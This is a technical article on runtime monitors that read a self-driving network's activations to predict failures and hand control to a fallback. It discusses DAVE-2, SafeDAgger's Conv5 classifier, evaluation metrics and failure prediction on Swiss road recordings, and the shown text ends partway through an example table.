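# Runtime safety monitors that read a driving network's internal activations

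## How a monitor can read a driving network and override it

Some self-driving systems use a single neural network, called a driving policy, to turn camera images into a steering angle, a braking command or a planned path. For every camera frame, the policy computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. A safety monitor can take these activations as input. It is usually a much smaller model, trained to estimate how likely the policy is to fail in the next moments. When the estimate is too high, the system switches to a fallback, which may be a human, a rule-based controller or a braking manoeuvre. Zhang and Cho (2016) built an early example in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attaching a small classifier to the last convolutional layer of a simulated car's steering network.

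A monitor cannot check the policy's outputs against the right answers, because no record of those answers exists while the car is moving. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists indirect methods: comparing the output with another sensor, testing it against domain knowledge such as Newton's laws, looking for inconsistencies over time, or examining the network's own decision mechanism. Activation monitors use the last method, which is available only for neural networks.

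### From camera frame to steering angle

The standard example of a convolutional driving network is DAVE-2, which NVIDIA built in 2015 and 2016 and later renamed PilotNet. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues trained it on recordings of human driving, with each image paired with the driver's steering command (*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). It has about 250,000 adjustable weights and ran at 30 frames per second in the test car.

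The network takes in a frame of 200 by 66 pixels in three colour planes, and a fixed first layer puts the pixel values on a common scale. Five convolutional layers follow. Each slides small grids of weights across its input to produce maps of where particular patterns occur in the picture. The first three move their grids two positions at a time, which roughly halves the height and width of the maps each time. The network then arranges the last maps in a single row of numbers and passes them through three fully connected layers, where every number feeds into every number of the next layer. The output is the inverse of the turning radius, 1/r, which is zero on a straight road, negative for a left turn and positive for a right turn. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) gives the size of each stage,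 so the activations can be counted.

| Stage | Shape | Numbers per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 planes of 66 × 200 | 39,600 |
| Convolutional layer 1 | 24 maps of 31 × 98 | 72,912 |
| Convolutional layer 2 | 36 maps of 14 × 47 | 23,688 |
| Convolutional layer 3 | 48 maps of 5 × 22 | 5,280 |
| Convolutional layer 4 | 64 maps of 3 × 20 | 3,840 |
| Convolutional layer 5 | 64 maps of 1 × 18 | 1,152 |
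| Fully connected layers | 100, then 50, then 10 | 160 |
| Output | inverse turning radius | 1 |

The NVIDIA engineers trained the network using only steering commands as labels, so they had to inspect its activations to learn what they represented. For a picture of an unpaved road, the maps of the first two layers showed the road's outline. For a picture of a forest with no road, they contained mostly noise. Deeper maps are coarser but more selective. Each cell in the fifth layer depends on a patch of 61 by 61 pixels, nearly the full height of the image. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) describes a visualisation method based on the premise that irrelevant detail drops away with depth. Applied to PilotNet, the method highlighted lane markings, the bases of parked cars and the grass at the road's edge. When the engineers shifted only the highlighted pixels sideways,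 the steering output changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

The convolutional layers mostly extract visual features and the fully connected layers mostly compute the steering command, though end-to-end training leaves no clear boundary between the two. Late layers give a monitor a compact representation close to the steering decision, but they may discard information that steering doesn't need. For instance, one of the *VisualBackProp* networks had learned to ignore horizontal road markings, which matter little for steering but which a monitor would need to warn that the car is about to run a stop line.

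Newer planners often use transformers, networks that hold a set of vectors and update each one with information from the others. Transformers keep the contents of a scene more separate than a stack of convolutional maps does. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) examines VAD, a 2023 planner that gives other road users their own vectors. VAD's planning vector has 512 numbers, of which 256 relate the car to other road users and 256 relate it to the map. The planner decodes this vector into six waypoints covering the next three seconds. A monitor designer can therefore choose which kind of content to read as well as how deep in the network to read.

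### Why policies trained by imitation drift

DAVE-2 learned by imitation. Training adjusted its weights until its steering matched a human's on images recorded while competent people drove, mostly in the middle of the lane. When the network steers, a small error moves the car slightly away from where a human would have driven. The next image is then a little unlike anything in the training data, so the next error is likely to be larger, and the car can end up in a position that no driver in the recordings reached.

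Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how much a policy's errors can compound. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step, measured on the expert's own drives. If errors didn't affect later steps, a drive of T steps would contain about Tε of them. But an error at step t may cause errors at all T − t remaining steps, so the bound is T²ε, which grows with the square of the drive's length. For one minute at ten decisions per second, T is 600. If ε is one in ten thousand, the expected number of mistakes is 0.06 when errors don't affect later steps, and the bound is 36. Some constructed problems reach this worst case, but a car that returns to the lane within a few steps stays much nearer the lower figure.

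Much of the work on these systems goes into teaching the network to recover when the car drifts off course. The DAVE-2 team mounted extra cameras to the left and right, and paired their off-centre views with steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. Even so, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) recall in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that an early version on a small wheeled robot drove a few tens of metres along a path and then wandered off it. The team suspected that the network could recover from sideways shifts but not from pointing in the wrong direction. They added rotated images to the training data, and the robot stayed on the path. Ross and colleagues proposed a more general remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which the learner drives, an expert says what to do in the states the learner reaches, and the learner is trained again with those answers added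 to the data.

None of this covers every state. Before a public demonstration in Las Vegas, the NVIDIA team tuned PilotNet on a closed course during a rainy spell. Its driving got worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lanes after the organisers changed the fencing and banners around the track. Retraining on the spot fixed both problems, but on an open road something has to detect such problems first.

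### The loop, and what its designer must decide

In *DeepPicar*, Bechtel, McEllhiney and colleagues (2017) rebuilt the DAVE-2 network on a toy car with a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Their control loop reads a frame, shrinks it, runs the network, sets the steering and waits for the next period. A monitor would run after the network and before the steering is set. It takes the activations h from one or more layers and computes a score s = g(h). If s is below a threshold τ, the network's command goes to the steering motor. Otherwise, the fallback's command replaces it. To train g, engineers usually freeze the network, record its activations over many drives, label each moment safe or unsafe, and fit a classifier, or probe, to the labeled data.

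Besides choosing a layer, designers must define failure. They can label moments when the policy's steering differs from an expert's by more than a set amount, or moments less than, say, two seconds before a collision. These labels can differ, since a large steering difference may be harmless on a wide, empty road. Collisions are what everyone cares about, but they are scarce and expensive to collect outside a simulator. Some monitors avoid failure labels and use a novelty score, which measures how much the activations differ from those on the training data. These monitors work to the extent that unfamiliar scenes are also dangerous.

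The choice of threshold balances missed failures against needless interventions, and the harm a needless intervention does depends on the fallback. A human needs time to look up and understand the situation. Automatic braking starts at once, but a needless hard stop on a motorway can itself cause a crash. In a simulator, the fallback can be a program with access to the exact position of every car, which is not available on a real road.

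Control must eventually return to the policy. The policy can keep processing images while the fallback drives, so the monitor can keep scoring them. But if the same threshold is used both to take control and to return it, a score that hovers around that threshold will switch control back and forth several times a second. Each exchange is slow when the fallback is a human. The DAVE-2 team allowed six seconds for a person to take the wheel, re-centre the car and restart the self-steering.

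Reading activations adds little computation, which is a large part of the case for it. The policy has already computed them, and the car needs no second perception system. A linear probe on the 1,152 numbers of DAVE-2's last convolutional layer takes about 1,152 multiplications per frame, while the network itself has roughly 27 million connections. A second full network would put a heavier load on the car's computer. On the toy car, Bechtel and colleagues measured a total loop time of about 23 milliseconds, but competition for the computer's shared memory could make the driving network run up to 11.6 times slower.

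The main worry is that the score depends only on the activations, so two scenes that produce identical activations get identical scores. If a pedestrian leaves no trace in the layer that the monitor reads, the policy may drive on, and the monitor will miss the pedestrian for the same reason. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) draws a useful distinction, although it studied small models that answer questions about simulated street scenes. In a "perceptual failure", a linear probe cannot find the needed information in the activations, while in a "cognitive failure" the probe finds it and the model still answers wrongly. The probes reliably detected whether a pedestrian was present, but they were much less reliable at detecting which way the pedestrian faced, and they got worse quickly as objects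 moved farther away. A monitor has a fair chance of catching cognitive failures. To catch perceptual ones, it has to rely on indirect signs, like the noise that the forest picture produced in DAVE-2's early layers, and some missed objects will leave no such sign.

### Counting the alarms

Monitor studies report some measures that are easy to misread. In an invented example, a drive of 1,000 frames at ten frames per second ends in a collision. The failure label covers the last two seconds (20 frames), and the other 980 frames count as safe. The table groups the frames into bands by the monitor's score, and its last three columns show the results of setting the threshold at the bottom of each band.

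| Score | Failure frames | Safe frames | Failures caught | False-positive rate | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 4.1% | 20% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 6 | 100 | 80% | 14.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 3 | 240 | 95% | 38.8% | 4.8% |
| 0 to 0.25 | 1 | 600 | 100% | 100% | 2% |

The false-positive rate is the share of safe frames that set off an alarm. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure frame scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The 20 failure frames and 980 safe frames here form 19,600 pairs, and the monitor ranks 17,400 of them correctly, counting a tie within a band as half. That gives an AUROC of 0.89, which most readers would call good. Yet 40 of the 50 alarms are false at the strictest threshold in the table, and the false share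 is even higher at looser thresholds.

The two facts are compatible because AUROC compares one failure with one safe frame at a time and takes no account of how many safe frames there are. The share of correct alarms, called precision, does depend on it. If the monitor catches a fraction r of failures, has a false-positive rate f, and failures make up a fraction p of all frames, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

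With p at 2%, the strictest threshold gives a precision of 20%. Had half of the 1,000 frames been failures, the same monitor with the same AUROC would have raised 250 correct alarms and about 20 false ones. Average precision, which averages precision over all levels of failures caught, reflects this difference. In the table it is 0.14, against 0.02 for a monitor that guesses. Because average precision depends on how common failures are, it means little without knowing their share of the test data. Advani and colleagues found that VAD's planned path came within a metre of another road user in 12.78% of frames. A probe on its planning vector predicted this with an AUROC of 0.705 and an average precision of 0.226, less than twice the 0.128 expected from guessing.

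Two per cent is high for a competent policy. By 2020, PilotNet averaged about 500 km of highway driving between human takeovers. At an assumed 100 km/h and 30 frames per second, that is 540,000 frames. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 540 safe frames for each takeover. Even if it flagged every frame in the two seconds before the takeover, nine in ten flagged frames would be false alarms. False alarms tend to come in runs, so there would be fewer separate interruptions. Designers can also require several high scores in a row before the monitor overrides the network, but this delays the warning.

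Whether an alarm comes in time depends on its lead time, the time from the first alarm to the failure. In the invented drive, ten of the last 20 frames exceed the strictest threshold. The warning comes two seconds before impact if they are the first ten of those 20, but only one second before if they are the last ten. Every figure in the table is the same in both cases. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres in a second and needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking, so a one-second warning of a stationary obstacle leaves no margin for delay.

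### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

All of these measures can be computed in open-loop testing, where the policy and the monitor process images from recorded drives without controlling the car. In closed-loop testing, usually done in a simulator, their outputs control the car and so affect every later image.

A driving network's error on recorded data can be a poor predictor of how well it drives. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained a varied set of steering networks in the CARLA simulator, measured their errors on recorded data and then let them drive. The correlation was weak, and networks with the same error could differ greatly in how well they drove. This is partly because the timing of errors matters. Errors that scatter left and right make a car wobble around its lane, while a steady bias to one side eventually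 makes it hit something. The correlation improved when the recordings included side-facing cameras, whose views are closer to those from a car that has strayed.

If failures are labelled by steering error in single frames, the monitor may learn to flag wobbles in the steering and miss a consistent bias. Recorded drives also cannot show what an override does, because once the fallback brakes or steers, the car's position no longer matches the recording. The simulator that Bojarski and colleagues built for DAVE-2 in 2016 partly addressed this. It warped recorded video to approximate the view from wherever the network had steered, and it triggered a virtual takeover when the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. The car's simulated position therefore responded to steering, but the other vehicles still moved as they had when filmed. In such a test, a false alarm that makes the car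 brake hard can never cause a rear-end collision.

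## SafeDAgger: a classifier on the last convolutional layer

DAgger trains a driving policy on the situations that its own driving leads to, but an expert has to supply the right action for each one. Zhang and Cho's method, SafeDAgger, adds a monitor so that the expert has to label fewer situations. The policy drives as long as the monitor predicts that the policy's steering will be close to the expert's, and otherwise the expert takes over. After training, the monitor can stay in the car as a safety system.

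### What DAgger asks of the expert

At each step of a drive, DAgger uses the expert's action with probability β and the learner's otherwise. Ross and colleagues typically set β to 1 in the first round, so the expert does all the driving, and found that setting it to 0 in all later rounds often worked best.

As a result, the bound on compounding errors falls from T²ε to roughly uTε. Here ε is the error rate on the states that the learners reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. If the expert can bring the car back within a few steps, u is small. For the one-minute drive with a bound of 36 mistakes, a u of 5 would lower the bound to 0.3, apart from a constant.

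DAgger is still in use. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to drive whole routes in simulated scenes rebuilt from real recordings. The policy drove, and a program with access to the map computed a path back to the route from the states the policy reached. A policy trained only on human recordings scored zero in 91 of 433 test scenes, meaning it caused a collision, left the road or strayed far from its route. Five rounds of DAgger reduced that number to about 35.

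Labeling every frame is easy for a program but hard for a person. Zhang and Cho point out that in DAgger the learner does most of the driving, so a human expert gets no feedback from the car on their own steering. Without that feedback people steer badly, which makes their labels worse, and constant labeling soon tires them.

### The network and its monitor

The driving policy takes a colour image of 160 by 72 pixels from a front-facing camera and outputs a steering angle between −1 and 1 and a yes-or-no braking command. The image passes through five convolutional layers. Each of the first four has 64 filters of 3 by 3, followed by a pooling step that keeps the largest value in every 2-by-2 block, which halves the height and width. The fifth layer, Conv5, has 128 filters of 5 by 5. If the convolutions preserve the size of their input, which the paper doesn't specify, Conv5 produces 128 maps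 of 4 by 10, or 5,120 numbers per frame.

Fully connected layers turn these numbers into 12 outputs. Only two of them, steering and braking, control the car. The other ten describe the scene: whether there is a lane to the left or right, whether there is a car ahead in each of three lanes and how far away it is, and the car's own position and angle in its lane. Zhang and Cho took the correct values from the simulator during training. They found that a network trained on all 12 outputs easily outperformed one trained only on steering and braking.

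The extra outputs probably helped the monitor too. Ten of the outputs depended on information about lanes and nearby cars, so Conv5 had to retain it, unlike the late layers of DAVE-2.

The monitor takes only the Conv5 activations as input. It passes them through two fully connected layers of rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero. A softmax then converts two final scores into probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe".

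The policy's steering command is a fixed function of the same Conv5 activations that the monitor reads, so in principle the monitor could predict that command. It doesn't have the expert's command, and if it could compute that exactly, it could replace the policy. Zhang and Cho argue that the monitor's task is easier because it only has to find a boundary between safe and unsafe states. For example, it might just learn that the policy does well on empty roads and badly on crowded ones.

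Zhang and Cho show ten frames that an early monitor classified as safe and ten it classified as unsafe, and conclude that it was responding to other cars and the start of a sharp curve. A monitor like this may be recognising difficult kinds of scene rather than particular mistakes by the policy. A classifier given only the camera image might have done the same, but Zhang and Cho did not test one.

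### Steering disagreement as the label

The expert in these experiments is a rule-based program, which Zhang and Cho call the reference policy. They count a frame as unsafe if the squared difference between the driving network's steering angle and the reference policy's exceeds 0.0025. The two angles may therefore differ by up to 0.05, which is 2.5% of the full range from −1 to 1.

In one invented frame, on a gentle bend, the reference driver steers 0.10 and the policy steers 0.13. The squared difference is 0.03² = 0.0009, so the frame is safe. In another, on a sharp bend, the reference driver steers 0.40 and the policy steers 0.32. The squared difference is 0.08² = 0.0064, so the frame is unsafe.

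Zhang and Cho chose the cutoff by looking at the policy's errors after its first round of training, so that about a fifth of the training examples (22.3%) would count as unsafe. They did not use crash data to choose it. A monitor that always output "safe" would be right on 77.7% of those examples.

The paper defines its safety labels inconsistently, which could confuse anyone rebuilding the system. The main text and the algorithm use 0 for unsafe and 1 for safe, but the appendix with the sample frames reverses them.

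The safety label compares only steering, so it ignores braking. Suppose a slow car is ahead, and the reference driver goes straight and brakes, while the policy outputs a steering value of 0.01 and doesn't brake. The squared difference in steering is 0.0001, so the frame is labeled safe even though the car is about to hit the one in front. The monitor isn't trained to detect missed braking, but it may catch some of these cases indirectly, since the reference driver often steers around slower cars and the flagged frames tended to contain traffic.

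Gao and colleagues measured how much limiting speed alone can affect failures. Their system also learned its path from the expert but not when to slow down. Instead, a rule limited its speed according to the estimated distance to the car ahead. When they removed the rule, the number of scenes that ended in an at-fault front collision rose from 15 to 76, while the number that ended with the car off the road or off its route rose only from 16 to 19.

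Zhang and Cho train the monitor by minimising its cross-entropy, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the monitor gave to the correct label. The penalty is 0.11 when the monitor gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 when it gives that probability to the wrong label. Missing an unsafe frame therefore carries the same penalty as an equally confident false alarm, although a miss can be far worse on the road. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) restates the rule with an alarm threshold of 0.5, which is separate from the 0.0025 cutoff that defines the label. The policy therefore keeps control when the monitor gives a frame a 40% probability of being unsafe.

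### The training loop

The algorithm has 12 lines, and the last two only close the loop and return the results.

1. The reference driver drives the training tracks. Its frames and commands form the first dataset, D₀.
2. It drives again to produce D_safe, a separate set for the monitor, which may be hard to obtain outside a simulator, as *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning* (2019) notes.
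3. The policy trains on D₀ by minimising the squared difference between its actions and the reference driver's.
4. The developers freeze the policy, label each frame in D₀ and D_safe by comparing the two steering angles, and train the monitor on both sets.
5. A series of rounds begins. Zhang and Cho ran up to three.
6. The car drives under the control of the policy and the monitor together. On each frame the policy drives if the monitor's answer is "safe", and the reference driver drives if it is "unsafe".
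7. The developers keep only the frames that the monitor flagged as unsafe and discard the rest.
8. They add the flagged frames to the policy's dataset.
9. The policy trains on the enlarged dataset.
10. The monitor trains again, on D_safe and the enlarged dataset, with labels based on the new policy.

Line 7 reduces the number of labels needed from the expert. When the monitor flags a frame, the reference driver takes control, so its recorded command can serve as the training label. The other frames need no label. With a human expert, the labels would also come from someone who is driving the car and can feel how it responds. Zhang and Cho also suggest that the flagged frames are better for training because they concentrate on situations that are difficult for the current policy.

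If the policy drifts into an unusual position and the monitor wrongly classifies it as safe, SafeDAgger discards the frame, so the expert never corrects the policy there. The frame is also missing from the monitor's own training data, which consists of flagged frames and drives by the reference driver, so the monitor isn't corrected either. Ordinary DAgger doesn't have this problem because the expert labels every state.

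Line 10 has to retrain the monitor partly because the monitor's labels depend on the policy. Suppose the new policy steers 0.39 on the sharp bend where the old one steered 0.32. The reference driver still steers 0.40, so the squared difference is now 0.0001 and the same frame is labeled safe. Without retraining, the monitor would keep overriding the policy on a bend it can now take.

Training the policy also changes the monitor's inputs. It alters the convolutional layers, so a given number in Conv5 may come to respond to a different pattern in the image. Engineers can avoid this by freezing the layers that the monitor reads. For example, Gao and colleagues froze openpilot's image encoder and trained only about 5% of the parameters, so a monitor attached to the encoder's output would have received the same activations for a given image before and after training. It would still have needed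 new labels, because the planned paths had changed.

Zhang and Cho argue that SafeDAgger keeps much of DAgger's theoretical guarantee if developers gradually raise the cutoff between rounds until every frame counts as safe and the policy does all the driving. In their experiments, they kept the cutoff at 0.0025, and the reference driver's share of the driving still shrank.

### Laps in a racing simulator

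Zhang and Cho ran their tests in TORCS, an open-source car-racing simulator, after changing its road surfaces to look like multi-lane highways. They used seven tracks for training and three for testing. On each training track they added 40 other cars, driven by the same program as the reference driver. This program follows its lane at up to the speed limit, changes lanes to pass a slower car if there is room, and brakes if there isn't. The system made 30 decisions a second, which Zhang and Cho considered sufficient for speeds below 50 mph (80 km/h).

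The experiments compared SafeDAgger with ordinary DAgger, giving both the same number of new training frames. DAgger's frames were chosen at random from those the reference driver had labelled.

| Round | Frames labelled for SafeDAgger | Frames labelled for DAgger | New training frames for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | up to 390,000 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 30,000 | up to 390,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | up to 390,000 | 10,000 |
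| Total | 70,000 | up to 1,170,000 | 70,000 |

At 30 frames a second, 70,000 frames is about 39 minutes of driving, and 1,170,000 is nearly 11 hours. The 2017 AAAI version of the paper, *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving*, reports that DAgger needed up to 39 times as many labels as SafeDAgger. That matches the third round, but over all three rounds the ratio is at most about 17. Since DAgger discarded most of its labelled frames, the experiment tests whether training on flagged frames improves the policy more than training on random ones. It doesn't show how well DAgger would have done with all its labels.

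Each test drive lasted up to three laps and ended early if the car left the track. Zhang and Cho tested each policy with and without the monitor, and on roads with and without other cars. They recorded the number of completed laps, the damage from bumping into other cars and the steering error.

The policy from line 3, trained only on the reference driver's own drives, did not drive reliably on its own, and training it on more examples of the same kind didn't solve the problem. With the monitor, it performed perfectly, and the reference driver was in control 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% of the time with traffic.

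After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly without the monitor. It improved faster than the policy trained with DAgger, and its takeover rate also fell faster. The takeover plot spans roughly 2% to 10%, but the paper gives exact figures only for the starting point.

In one additional run, Zhang and Cho trained the monitor to predict whether the policy would deviate from the reference driver one second later. They report a similar trend, without giving figures, and conclude that the method is realistic enough to deploy. One second, in which a car at 50 mph covers about 22 metres, is plenty of time for a program to take over but too little for a person who has been looking elsewhere.

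The AAAI version reports the same main results: 77.7% of training examples safe, and takeovers of 7.11% and 10.81%. It renames the "safety policy" a "safety classifier" and changes "autonomous" to "simulated" driving in the title. Zhang and Cho also expand on the idea that the monitor is a kind of value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates the future reward a policy can expect from a given state. They say the two are the same if the only reward comes at the end of a drive and is 1 if the policy acted exactly like the reference driver and 0 otherwise. But that reward measures imitation, and to estimate the chance of a crash, the monitor would need labels that depend on what happens after each frame, whereas each steering label depends on a single frame.

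### Misses and false alarms

The successful laps show that the policy, the monitor and the reference driver worked well together, but they are much weaker evidence of how good the monitor is. Whenever the monitor raised an alarm, the reference driver took over at once. It had nearly perfect information because it read the positions of lanes and cars directly from the simulator, and a real car has no such fallback. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning* describes the handover as a stand-in for a human taking the wheel, but no human took part in the tests.

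*HG-DAgger* (2018) reports tests with a human expert in a real vehicle, driving among simulated obstacles. The expert decided when to take over, by turning the steering wheel, and gave control back by pressing a button. This only works if the person can quickly recognise danger and react to it. A monitor could spare people from watching constantly, but they would then know less about the situation when they took over.

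The tests were also short, with at most nine laps in each traffic condition (up to three on each of three tracks). Even if the laps were independent, a system that failed on a quarter of them would complete nine in a row about 7.5% of the time. There was also little room for improvement. The published plot of average laps runs only from two to three, so even the policies without a monitor completed at least two on average.

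It would have been useful to compare SafeDAgger's monitor with one that raises alarms at random. If the reference driver controlled a random 7.11% of frames, it would correct the car about twice a second, which might be enough to keep the car in its lane on a road without traffic. Setting DAgger's mixing probability β to 0.0711 would provide this test. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the success came from choosing the right moments to take over and how much from having an excellent driver step in often.

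Zhang and Cho also do not report how many unsafe frames the monitor missed or how many of its alarms were false. They could have easily measured both, since the reference driver is a program that could have run alongside the policy, without controlling the car, and supplied the correct label for every frame.

The reported figures are hard to interpret. The label marked 22.3% of the training examples as unsafe, even though the policy had already trained on them. One would expect at least as many unsafe frames on unfamiliar tracks, but the monitor flagged only 10.81% with traffic and 7.11% without. Perhaps the test tracks were easier. If not, the monitor missed many frames that would be labeled unsafe, and the car still got around the track, which would suggest that many of those frames weren't dangerous. After the third round the policy could complete every lap alone, so the remaining alarms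 must have been unnecessary for finishing.

Hoque and colleagues counted misses when they tested SafeDAgger's rule on a physical robot arm that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. A human took over when a classifier predicted a large disagreement between the robot's action and the human's. The robot failed all ten trials without help and succeeded in two with SafeDAgger's rule. In three of the eight failures, the classifier did not hand control to the human although the robot's action was far from what the human would have done. In the other five, the robot ran out of moves, mainly because the human's turns were too short to get it past the hard parts. The robot could pause while it waited for the human, which a car in traffic can't do.

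These results concern a different task, and Hoque and colleagues describe the classifier as a function of the robot's state, without mentioning the policy's activations. Other experiments labelled "SafeDAgger" differ even more from the original. *ASkDAgger* (2025) explains that later researchers redefined SafeDAgger as any rule based on the disagreement between learner and teacher, and implements it using value estimates from a robot-manipulation model. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) still cites SafeDAgger's "doubt" model as a way to limit a learner's control to states where it can be trusted. But the later comparisons provide little evidence of how well a classifier on Conv5 predicts a driving network's failures.

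### Agreement with an expert and safety

Even if the monitor detected every disagreement, the car's safety would depend on how well disagreement predicts danger. In *DropoutDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) argue that a single cutoff for disagreement is too strict when the car is far from danger and too lax when it is close. Beside a barrier, for instance, even a steering difference of less than 0.05 could cause a crash.

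Menda and colleagues also tested an ideal version of SafeDAgger, which compares the learner's action with the expert's actual one at every step, so it never misses a disagreement. With a simulated running robot, the learner and expert together did worse than the expert alone, even though the cutoff had been tuned for the task. This version has no classifier, so the rule itself must have let through harmful actions. With a simple simulated car that had to find its way out of a room, the ideal rule did keep the system safe.

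Across driving networks, Codevilla and colleagues found a weak correlation, 0.39, between squared steering error on ordinary expert drives and the rate of completed trips. The correlation rose to 0.64 with a measure closer to SafeDAgger's label, which counts the frames where the error exceeds a set fraction of the expert's steering angle. For example, two networks had similar average errors, but one crashed in every trial while the other completed most of them. The network that crashed had made a large, brief mistake in a turn, which a cutoff applied to each frame can detect even when the average error barely changes.

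This supports using a cutoff, though not necessarily a fixed one. On a straight road, SafeDAgger labels a steady error of 0.04 as safe, at least until the car has drifted far enough for the reference driver to steer back more sharply. A cutoff proportional to the reference driver's steering would flag the error at once, because that steering is close to zero.

Newer planners, which output a path instead of a steering angle, still have this problem. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for seven planners and found no significant relationship between a planner's distance from the recorded human path and its driving score in simulation (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). Seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. But a score based on collisions, staying on the road and making progress had a rank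 correlation of 0.90 with driving performance across only eight planners. This is a reason to base failure labels on what happens to the car rather than on what an expert would have done.

Both studies compare whole networks, but a monitor has to pick out the dangerous moments in a single network's driving. Disagreement with the expert could still help with that, even if it is a poor way to rank networks. It would fail when the policy is safe despite disagreeing with the expert, or in danger despite agreeing.

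Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid unnecessary takeovers in *TubeDAgger* by replacing SafeDAgger's classifier with a "reach-tube", the range of states the expert is likely to be in at each moment of a task. The learner keeps control as long as it stays well inside the tube, even if it acts differently from the expert. In simulated control tasks, this led to fewer handovers than a method that used the classifier. But the tube only works if the system knows how far into the task it is, so it suits a robot that repeats the same movement better than a car on an open road.

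The second situation is more worrying, and Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) found in *RoG-DAgger* that it is common just before a collision. Their expert was PDM-Lite, a program with full access to the simulated scene and a near-perfect record on a standard driving benchmark. They let a camera-based policy drive until it collided, then went back to the moments before and calculated what would have happened if the car had followed the expert's plan from there. In roughly 30% of those moments, the car would still have been heading for a collision. PDM-Lite follows a fixed route and brakes when it predicts a collision, but sometimes it is too late to stop and the car has to swerve. SafeDAgger's rule would count a policy as safe in those moments if it copied PDM-Lite's steering perfectly.

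## Swiss road recordings: predicting failure two seconds ahead

Zhang and Cho tested their monitor in a racing simulator, with a program as the expert. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, applied the idea to real driving. They compared a driving network's commands with the human driver's actions in about 150,000 short sequences recorded by a camera car in Switzerland. To give an earlier warning, their monitor estimates whether the network will go wrong at any point in the next two seconds.

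### One design, two networks

The driving network makes four decisions a second. For each, it uses the current camera frame, the three frames before it, and the car's recent speeds and steering-wheel angles. Each frame passes through ResNet34, a 34-layer convolutional network that Hecker and colleagues had pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two fully connected layers then turn each frame's output into 1,024 numbers.

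Three long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) then process the sequence one time step at a time, each keeping a running summary of what came before. The largest, with 128 hidden units, handles the visual features, and the other two, with 16 units each, handle the past speeds and steering angles. The driving network joins the three summaries and computes a steering angle and a speed.

The network's steering-wheel angle differed from the human driver's by 3.66° on average, and its speed by 0.15 metres per second. The speed figure is less impressive than it looks because, on a recorded drive, the network's input includes the speed the human chose a moment earlier.

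The failure predictor has the same design as the driving network up to the last few layers, which output scores for "safe" and "hazardous". Hecker and colleagues write that the driving and failure tasks share all the other layers. If they mean the trained weights, the predictor reads the driving network's own activations, as SafeDAgger's monitor did. But their account of the training suggests that they used two separate networks. They trained the driving network on one dataset and the failure predictor on another, describe every ResNet layer as trainable, and don't mention freezing any. They trained three failure predictors, one for each definition of failure, against a single driving network. If training the predictors had changed weights that the driving network was using, it would also have changed the commands that the predictors' labels were based on.

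The paper establishes that the predictor and the driving network share an architecture. The predictor may have started from a copy of the driving network's weights, but the two sets would then have diverged during training. Guo, Kurup and Shah (2018), in *Is it Safe to Drive?*, likewise describe the predictor as another network, and Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, adds that it works only from sensor inputs.

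On this reading, the predictor gets information about the driving network only from its training labels. It can learn that the network often fails at busy junctions, but it can't detect that something unusual is happening inside the network on a particular frame. It also roughly doubles the computation. If the predictor had reused the driving network's summaries, which come to 160 numbers if each LSTM passes on its final state, its own layers would have needed only about 83,000 weights, compared with more than 20 million in ResNet34 alone.

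### A label that covers two seconds

The label takes two steps. First, each sample counts as a failure if the network's steering angle differs from the human's by at least a threshold Tₐ, or its speed by at least a threshold Tₛ:

gₜ = 1 if |steering error| ≥ Tₐ or |speed error| ≥ Tₛ, and 0 otherwise.

Second, the moment t counts as hazardous if any sample from t to t + 8 is a failure:

Gₜ = gₜ OR gₜ₊₁ OR … OR gₜ₊₈.

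The label depends on the current sample and the next eight, which cover two seconds at four samples a second. Unlike SafeDAgger's label, it includes speed, so it can also reflect a failure to brake.

Hecker and colleagues used three pairs of thresholds: 5° and 2 km/h, 7° and 3 km/h, and 10° and 5 km/h. The invented sequence below uses the loosest pair, and all errors after the last row are small.

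| Sample | Time | Steering error | Speed error | Failure now? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 2° | 0.3 km/h | no | safe |
| 1 | 0.25 s | 3° | 0.4 km/h | no | hazardous |
| 2 to 7 | 0.5 to 1.75 s | up to 4° | up to 0.8 km/h | no | hazardous |
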